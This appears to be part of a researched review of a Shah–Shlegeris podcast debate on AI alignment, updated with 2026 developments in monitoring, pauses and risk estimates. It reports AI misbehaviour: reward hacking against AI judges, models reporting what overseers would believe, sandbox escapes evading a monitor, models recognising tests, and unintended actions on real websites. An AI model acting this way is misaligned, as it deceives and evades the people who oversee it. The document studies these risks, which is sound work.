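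These experiments used debate only to judge finished models, although the original proposal was to train with it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from training with debate. With ordinary AI feedback, accuracy eventually collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge. Debate prevented the collapse, but accuracy leveled off below what training on known correct answers can achieve. The study did not test whether the benefit carries over to tasks without checkable answers, which are the tasks that need debate.

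### Knowing what the system knows

A judge can still go wrong if the model knows something relevant that the judge doesn't. A supervisor has *universality* if it knows everything relevant that the supervised system knows, including any plan to deceive. Shah explained this with an example of Christiano's. Developers train an AI to write original novels and let it read a million books. It finds that it can score well by combining plot points and passages from five of them. Unless the supervisor knows which books the AI used, the only way to check is to read all million, so supervising the AI takes far more work than running it. A supervisor with universality would know that the AI had copied to make the book seem original, and could penalize it.

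Shah thought he might be more excited about universality than about factored cognition, and had grown more optimistic about achieving it as he read Christiano's posts. Shlegeris said universality would resolve "like half of my problem with safety".

The two then swapped their usual roles, with Shah the more worried. He pointed out that an AI with no plan to deceive anyone today could form one later, perhaps to its own surprise, when it first had the chance to do something enormous that people would oppose. Shlegeris wasn't worried. He thought that if he could trust a system about as smart as ten smart people to give its best arguments that it was misaligned, any remaining disasters would be pure accidents. Shah answered that people are often wrong about their future preferences, as when teenagers in love swear to love each other forever. Shlegeris replied that developers could select AI systems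 for accurate knowledge of themselves, which nobody had done with teenagers.

That reply works where developers can check the AI's predictions about itself, but they can't easily check what it would do with powers no AI has yet had. Shah doubted that people would coordinate to fix such a subtle problem before it appeared in any existing system, and Shlegeris admitted that his own pessimism about coordination probably applied here too.

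In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a closely related problem, *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond that its owners watch through a camera. A thief tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone. The AI may know the diamond is gone, but if people trained it by rewarding answers they believed to be correct, it may have learned to report what the picture would lead them to believe. An AI that does this gives the same answers as an honest one in every case people can check.

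Developers now rely on a more modest method, which is to have a second AI check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Many models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than watching only what a model does. But a model might not write down everything that matters.

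Several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks. The researchers who made this estimate had earlier forecast that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

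AISI also had models try to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits their access, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behavior takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

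The decline may be partly a side effect of progress. OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a possible partial remedy, an extra stage of training that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It made monitoring easier in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. But universality requires much more than reasoning that helps to predict an answer.

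### Robust motives

Universality would also leave open how an AI will behave in situations it has never encountered. A robust system doesn't fail catastrophically when circumstances differ slightly from the ones its developers had in mind. The best-known failures are adversarial examples. For instance, changing a photo of a panda too slightly for people to see can make an image classifier 99% confident that it shows a gibbon. Shah believed a disputed paper's explanation that classifiers detect real patterns too faint for people to notice. These patterns help to identify new photos, but small changes can disrupt them.

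Game-playing agents have similar weaknesses. In a CHAI experiment, two simulated robots learned soccer by playing against each other, one as kicker and one as goalkeeper. The researchers then stopped training the kicker and trained a new goalkeeper to beat it. The new goalkeeper learned to fall down and flail, and the kicker usually failed even to touch the ball.

The connection to catastrophe isn't obvious. A real attacker would have no reason to stick to invisible changes, and the review calls them "in no way a realistic threat model". Shah mainly wanted an AI's motivation to be robust, so that it would try to do what people want in every situation likely to arise. Shlegeris separated ordinary reliability, which he expected the rest of the world to deal with, from inner alignment, which he cared about and called half of the AI safety problem or more. He wasn't very optimistic about solving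 inner alignment with prosaic techniques. Shah was more hopeful that solutions to ordinary failures would help with motivation.

Shah and Shlegeris both thought image classifiers were a reasonable place to start. Shah expected adversarial examples to mostly go away with more data and bigger networks. Shlegeris guessed that classifiers would resist small perturbations within 5 or 10 years, with the help of adversarial training, in which a model is trained on altered images. He said that if they still failed after about ten years, he would be "super pessimistic" about the harder problem.

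Progress by 2024 was slower than this suggests. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported a record on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Their model classified 74% of the images correctly when they had been altered to fool it, while the best models get nearly all the unaltered images right. The researchers projected that larger models and more data would raise accuracy on altered images slowly, and that it would level off near 90%. People also level off at about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show what their labels say. The shorter deadline was 2025, and the longer one is 2030.

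The review describes a version of adversarial training that addresses an AI's motives, with the narrower goal of making the AI *corrigible*. Roughly, a corrigible AI doesn't try to deceive people, asks when it is unsure what they want, and shuts down when told to. A second AI would use tools for reading the first AI's internal workings to search for situations in which the first would not behave this way, and developers would then train those failures away. Ordinary training makes failures rare on average, but a single failure to be corrigible might be a disaster. The second AI should ideally be more capable than the first, and developers would need to be able to trust it, which is one reason to want amplification or debate.

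Models may also notice that they are in a test. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, though this doesn't show that it behaved differently as a result. If an AI can tell a staged opportunity to seize power from a real one, training on staged ones may teach it only how to behave in tests.

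## Incentives, takeoff and what research to do

Better training methods help only if developers use them, and Shah expected that they would. Everyone who builds or buys an AI system wants it to do what they ask, so he thought people with no special interest in AI risk would also work on alignment. Shlegeris thought companies would fix the easy, visible part of the problem and leave the rest.

### Why products might stay misaligned

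Shlegeris gives almost every Uber driver five stars, although he finds some much more pleasant than others. He thought the service would be noticeably better for him if the good drivers earned 30% more than the mediocre ones, yet Uber doesn't try very hard to find out which are which. He admitted that an Uber executive might laugh at this and say that most riders care more about the price. But he argued that some other problem always matters more to the business at the time, so a flaw like this can go unfixed for years, even after everybody has come to depend on the system.

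He imagined a company selling city governments planning advice written by a language model. The advice has to sound good or nobody will buy it, but it is much less clear that a city would ever think to demand better alignment.

Shah replied that companies usually know about such flaws and decide they aren't worth fixing. He expected this to change as AI takes on more important work. He also expected *warning shots*, visible but survivable AI failures that lead people to take the problem more seriously. In his example, an AI cashier that prioritizes tips over collecting money passes all the company's internal checks, then starts giving away meals to get bigger tips, and people are appalled and demand something better.

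Shlegeris didn't think either mechanism was enough. Developers who insist on well-aligned products will lose customers to rivals whose products do more, unless customers can tell which products are aligned, which he thought would be really hard. Shah said that regulation usually solves this problem, as it has with cars and aircraft. Shlegeris answered that a country without such rules could make enormous amounts of money from unsafe AI. He added that cars are a lot less safe in poor countries. Everyone gets the safer airliners, though, because much of the cost of safety goes into the design and only two big companies make airliners.

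Shah's most effective example was Waymo, which had introduced self-driving cars much more slowly than its competitors. He believed this was mostly because of safety concerns. Shlegeris called the example "interesting and slightly persuasive", but he pictured companies releasing more powerful systems every year, with a leader that holds one back dropping from first place to fourth. Shah imagined more than 100 companies, 10 or 20 of them front-runners, holding back either by agreement or because of international rules. Shlegeris did not see how so many companies would manage to hold back.

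### The record with other dangerous technologies

When Shlegeris asked for a high-stakes problem the world had handled well, Shah suggested biosecurity. Shlegeris said that if the world did no better with AI, "there's no way we're okay". He argued that biology can get by with sloppy rules because hardly anyone has a reason to kill everybody. He guessed that 99% of synthetic biologists would agree that everyone dying would be bad, but that far fewer than half would agree that doing really dangerous research is bad, and Shah offered to bet on it.

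In the comments under the transcript, Shah wrote that he had not explained himself well. He didn't think biosecurity was as good as it should be, but he was surprised that, despite bioweapons programs and experiments that make viruses more dangerous, the worst accident he knew of was an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, which killed about 100 people. He was assuming that COVID-19 did not come from a laboratory, and said he would change his mind significantly if it had.

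They disagreed about nuclear weapons in the same way. Shlegeris pointed to secret American threats of first strikes, described by the former military analyst Daniel Ellsberg. Shah gave more weight to the absence of any nuclear war. He thought that surviving several real close calls a year for decades would have taken implausible luck, so he suspected that people misunderstand how close those calls were.

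Shlegeris returned to the subject three months later in *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), a post written as an argument with an imaginary optimist. The optimist says that Shlegeris would have lost money in 1945 by betting on how many nuclear weapons would be fired in the next fifty years. Shlegeris concedes this, but says he would have won most bets about whether people would be reckless, such as whether anyone would build a doomsday machine. He might have given a 30% chance to nobody firing a nuclear weapon, so that outcome would not count heavily against his judgment. An optimist who gave only 5% to each of many reckless acts that then happened would have done worse.

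Shah commented that he mostly agreed with the optimist and thought some filter probably prevents the worst failures, even if nobody knows what it is. Another commenter objected that people can only look back on disasters that left survivors, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Shah replied that this selection effect matters little for a disaster that kills 10% of humanity, and no accident has done that either. The Second World War killed about 2%, but he was mainly talking about accidents, which nearly everyone wants to prevent. David Manheim later added that Shlegeris would have lost some of his bets on recklessness, since governments had agreed to arms treaties and inspections, and several countries had given up nuclear weapons.

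Shah also pointed out that his own view already takes a lot of evidence of danger into account. If the starting probability that a technology will accidentally cause human extinction is 0.1%, raising it to 10% multiplies the odds by about 110, and raising it to 50% multiplies them by about 1,000. Going from 10% to 50% therefore requires another factor of nine, which a few more stories of human folly don't justify if they are the kind of story that got Shah to 10%.

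The clean record is evidence, but I think it is weaker evidence about AI, because a company may earn a fortune by releasing a risky AI system, while a laboratory gains nothing by leaking anthrax. Shah also mentioned a survey about the effect of COVID-19 on biological risks, in which experts were a bit more pessimistic than his view would predict, but more optimistic than Shlegeris's view would predict.

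### Incidents and pauses in 2026

Six years later, developers do sometimes hold back even when it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

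Anthropic had its own warning shots. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These cases resemble Shah's cashier example because the failures did little damage and led to stricter rules. OpenAI's own tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra without any customer having to notice a problem, which also fits Shah's account.

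But the pauses were short, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. So there is good evidence that developers will give up something for safety, as Shah expected, but little that they will give up as much as Shlegeris thinks necessary. None of these delays shows what a company would do if holding back meant losing its place to a rival.

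Shah also assumed that people who understood the danger would not want to build AI that might kill them. Yet Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Amodei, who runs one of the leading developers, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%. Running the company is consistent with that estimate if he expects others to build the technology anyway, but then fear alone doesn't solve the coordination problem.

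Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked why an agreement should be so difficult when the people who would have to make it include Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all say that AI poses a huge risk. They are far fewer than the front-runners Shah imagined, which should make agreement easier. Competition law is one obstacle. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies in September, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. A lawsuit doesn't show that any agreement existed or that a court would forbid one, but it gives companies a reason to be careful about making one. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while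 Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for the waiver.

Shah's description of work inside Google DeepMind partly supports Shlegeris. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others. He said the company cares about safety but can do only a few things for it at a time, so outsiders do best to think of it as apathetic. This resembles Shlegeris's account of Uber, where something else always needs fixing first. Shah also thought companies could easily abandon public commitments, and preferred supervision by outside auditors who know the details, as central banks supervise commercial banks. The host, Rob Wiblin, recorded the interview on 4 December 2025, before any of the pauses described above.

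### Gradual and fast takeoff

Warning shots are useful only if people have time to respond to them. In a *gradual takeoff*, AI progress accelerates without a sudden jump, while in a *fast takeoff* it jumps far above the earlier trend. Shah said the most important contested question in alignment is probably which kind of takeoff will happen.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano defines takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (In the transcript, Shlegeris mistakenly explains the four-year period as growth by "a factor four".) Shlegeris said in the episode that output currently takes about 20 years to double, which means growth of about 3.5% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

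Even in a gradual takeoff, therefore, the world would be changing rapidly before AI reached human level. Shlegeris thought that AI no smarter than an octopus might have as much impact as the industrial revolution. At 18 he had imagined a few people solving alignment in a laboratory while everyone else ignored them, but nobody could ignore AI in a gradual takeoff.

The main argument for a gradual takeoff is that when many people are trying to do something, somebody usually does it fairly well before anyone does it very well. So an AI that is somewhat good at improving itself should come before one that is extremely good at it. Price may also make the transition more gradual. In a talk published as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), Shlegeris said that AI as smart as an average person would hardly change the world if it cost $500,000 an hour to run, but that things would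 get "really, really wild" at $10 an hour.

A fast takeoff would probably require a new approach to overtake deep learning and then reach human level very quickly. Shlegeris found this fairly plausible. He guessed that the number of very smart teenagers who had always wanted to be AI researchers might have grown tenfold in a decade, and that some problems may need such people. Shah replied that researchers would soon use up the easy improvements in a new approach too, so progress would become gradual again unless the first version was already close to human level. Shlegeris thought it might be, and agreed that this was "an insane sounding claim".

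Shlegeris gave gradual takeoff a 70% chance. Shah gave it 95% if AGI arrived within a couple of decades, about 80% if it took three to five decades, and 65 to 70% if it took centuries. His estimate fell with longer timelines because they leave more time for a new approach to appear. When Shlegeris was surprised that the last figure was so low, Shah said 80% might be right there too. These estimates didn't take other people's opinions into account. Shah predicted that five hours of conversation with someone from MIRI would raise his probability of a fast takeoff.

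Shah still expects smooth progress, which he explained to 80,000 Hours as capabilities rising steadily with the computing power and labor that go into research. If AI systems start doing the research, the labor could grow so quickly that progress becomes very fast in calendar time. Christiano's test is based on calendar time, so an economy could fail it even if each AI system were only slightly better than the one before. Smooth progress in Shah's sense therefore doesn't guarantee years to learn from warning shots.

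### Do tests on weaker systems help?

Shah thought it was very hard to solve problems in advance, and he was optimistic about gradual takeoff largely because it would let people test safety techniques on real AI systems. Shlegeris asked him to imagine AI at three levels of capability: a dog, a human and a thousand John von Neumanns. Some ways of controlling dogs don't work on people. If a safety problem occurs only in superhuman systems, nobody can test a solution to it on weaker ones.

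Shah said that a neural network able to replace a dog's brain could probably learn to do many other things better than humans. Such a network might already be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, he said, and motivation problems like the cashier's could appear even earlier. Shlegeris answered that he was talking about whether people could test their solutions, and they didn't discuss the point further.

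Shah's reply does not resolve Shlegeris's doubt, because finding a problem early does not prove that its solution will keep working. Shah has since accepted much of that doubt. In a comment on Shlegeris's post, he wrote that warning shots about outer alignment would not help very much against inner alignment failures. In 2025 he said that the good behavior of current models was not much evidence about future ones, because people can still follow what current models are doing. But he expected researchers to foresee many of the underlying difficulties and make progress on them. His team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, according to a passage quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*.

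In the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), Shah doubted that companies would notice hidden failures without teams dedicated to finding them.

### Fifty percent and five percent

When Perry asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, Shlegeris said 50% and Shah said 5%.

The conditions Shah attached to his risk estimates are not entirely consistent. He first called the 5% unconditional, then said it assumed a gradual takeoff. He gave 10% as the risk if longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) did nothing about it, but then agreed with Perry that 10% was the risk in a fast takeoff *with* their help. The 10% came from an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), where he also put the chance of doom in a fast takeoff at about 70%, a number he said he trusted even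 less than the others. If the risk is 5% in a gradual takeoff and 70% in a fast one, the total risk is about 8% given a 5% chance of fast takeoff, and 18% given a 20% chance.

The two were much closer on the technical problem. A *competitive alignment technique* is a way to align an AI with almost no added expense or loss of performance. Shlegeris thought there was about a 30% chance of having good ones by the time they mattered, which Shah thought was a bit high. Shah's estimate of the risk therefore can't have been ten times lower because he was more optimistic about the technical problem.

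A rough calculation shows where the difference must be. Shlegeris said only that things would probably be reasonably okay with such techniques, so suppose the risk is then 5%. If $x$ is the risk without them, his numbers give

$$0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7x = 0.5, \qquad x \approx 0.69$$

He must therefore have expected disaster about 70% of the time if alignment remained costly. Shah's total of 5% implies a risk of at most about 7% without good techniques, even if those techniques would remove the risk completely. Shah must have expected society to pay for safety, or to delay dangerous systems, in nearly all cases without such techniques. Shlegeris similarly concluded in the episode that the main disagreement might be about coordination and incentives.

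Their different views of coordination may not be the whole explanation. Commenting on Shlegeris's post in July 2020, Shah put the risk at about 10% and guessed he might say 30% if he shared Shlegeris's view of coordination. That would close only half the gap between 10% and 50%. They may also have been estimating different risks. In 2021 Shah told the Future of Life Institute that his usual figure was the chance of human extinction from a failure of intent alignment, which leaves out other existential catastrophes. He repeated 5% and 10% but called them cached answers, and gave a very uncertain 33 to 70% for a world in which nobody tried to solve the problem.

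In 2026, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover has about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Together, these estimates would imply about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction. Shah told 80,000 Hours that catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen but is plausible enough to justify a lot of work.

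In the episode, Shlegeris's median date for AGI was about 2040 and Shah's was about 2050, although in 2019 Shah had told AI Impacts that there was roughly a 50% chance of AGI within two decades. Shlegeris's newer estimate implies at least a 35% chance that by about 2036 AI will be powerful enough to take over. In a 2025 Google DeepMind safety paper, Shah and his co-authors considered AGI by 2030 plausible, though Fortune (2025) quoted them as saying they "are highly uncertain" about timing.

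### What they wanted people to work on

Perry asked both guests what they would do with far more money and influence. Shah wanted better introductions for newcomers and better arguments for AI risk, since he didn't think the field had really robust ones. He was particularly interested in universality and interpretability. He also wanted people to describe in detail what AGI might look like. For example, it might emerge from many agents competing in a complicated simulated world, and researchers could ask what the alignment problem would be in that case.

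Shlegeris was enthusiastic about workshops, such as the ones he helped run at MIRI for computer scientists, and about more research on factored cognition. He wanted someone to learn a lot of evolutionary biology and apply it to AI, because evolution is an optimization process that produced optimizers. He was reading the history of science to learn what holds fields back and when they make sudden progress. Shah thought good research was scarcer than people entering the field.

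Both saw some downside to publishing ideas that might speed up AI development or encourage a race. Shah usually thought the benefits of open discussion were greater, and Shlegeris noted that fear of revealing too much makes safety research harder.

Shah favored talking to governments about present problems, such as recommender systems, but not yet about AGI, because he thought governments act only once a field has reached consensus. Shlegeris was unsure, and worried that nearly everyone planning for AI governance assumed the technical problem would be easy. Shah's priorities have since moved toward governance. He told 80,000 Hours that if he had to change careers, his top two choices would be rating companies on their safety practices and working out how governance could keep up with AI-accelerated research.

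At the end of the episode, Shlegeris asked for a specific, internally consistent account of how AI might develop, with world output for every year until an intelligence explosion. He said he couldn't write even one, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, provides part of what he asked for. It follows events almost month by month through 2027 and gives figures for computing power, company revenue and the speed of AI research, but not yearly world output. It also describes a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within about a year, so it doesn't provide the slower trajectory that Shlegeris couldn't write.
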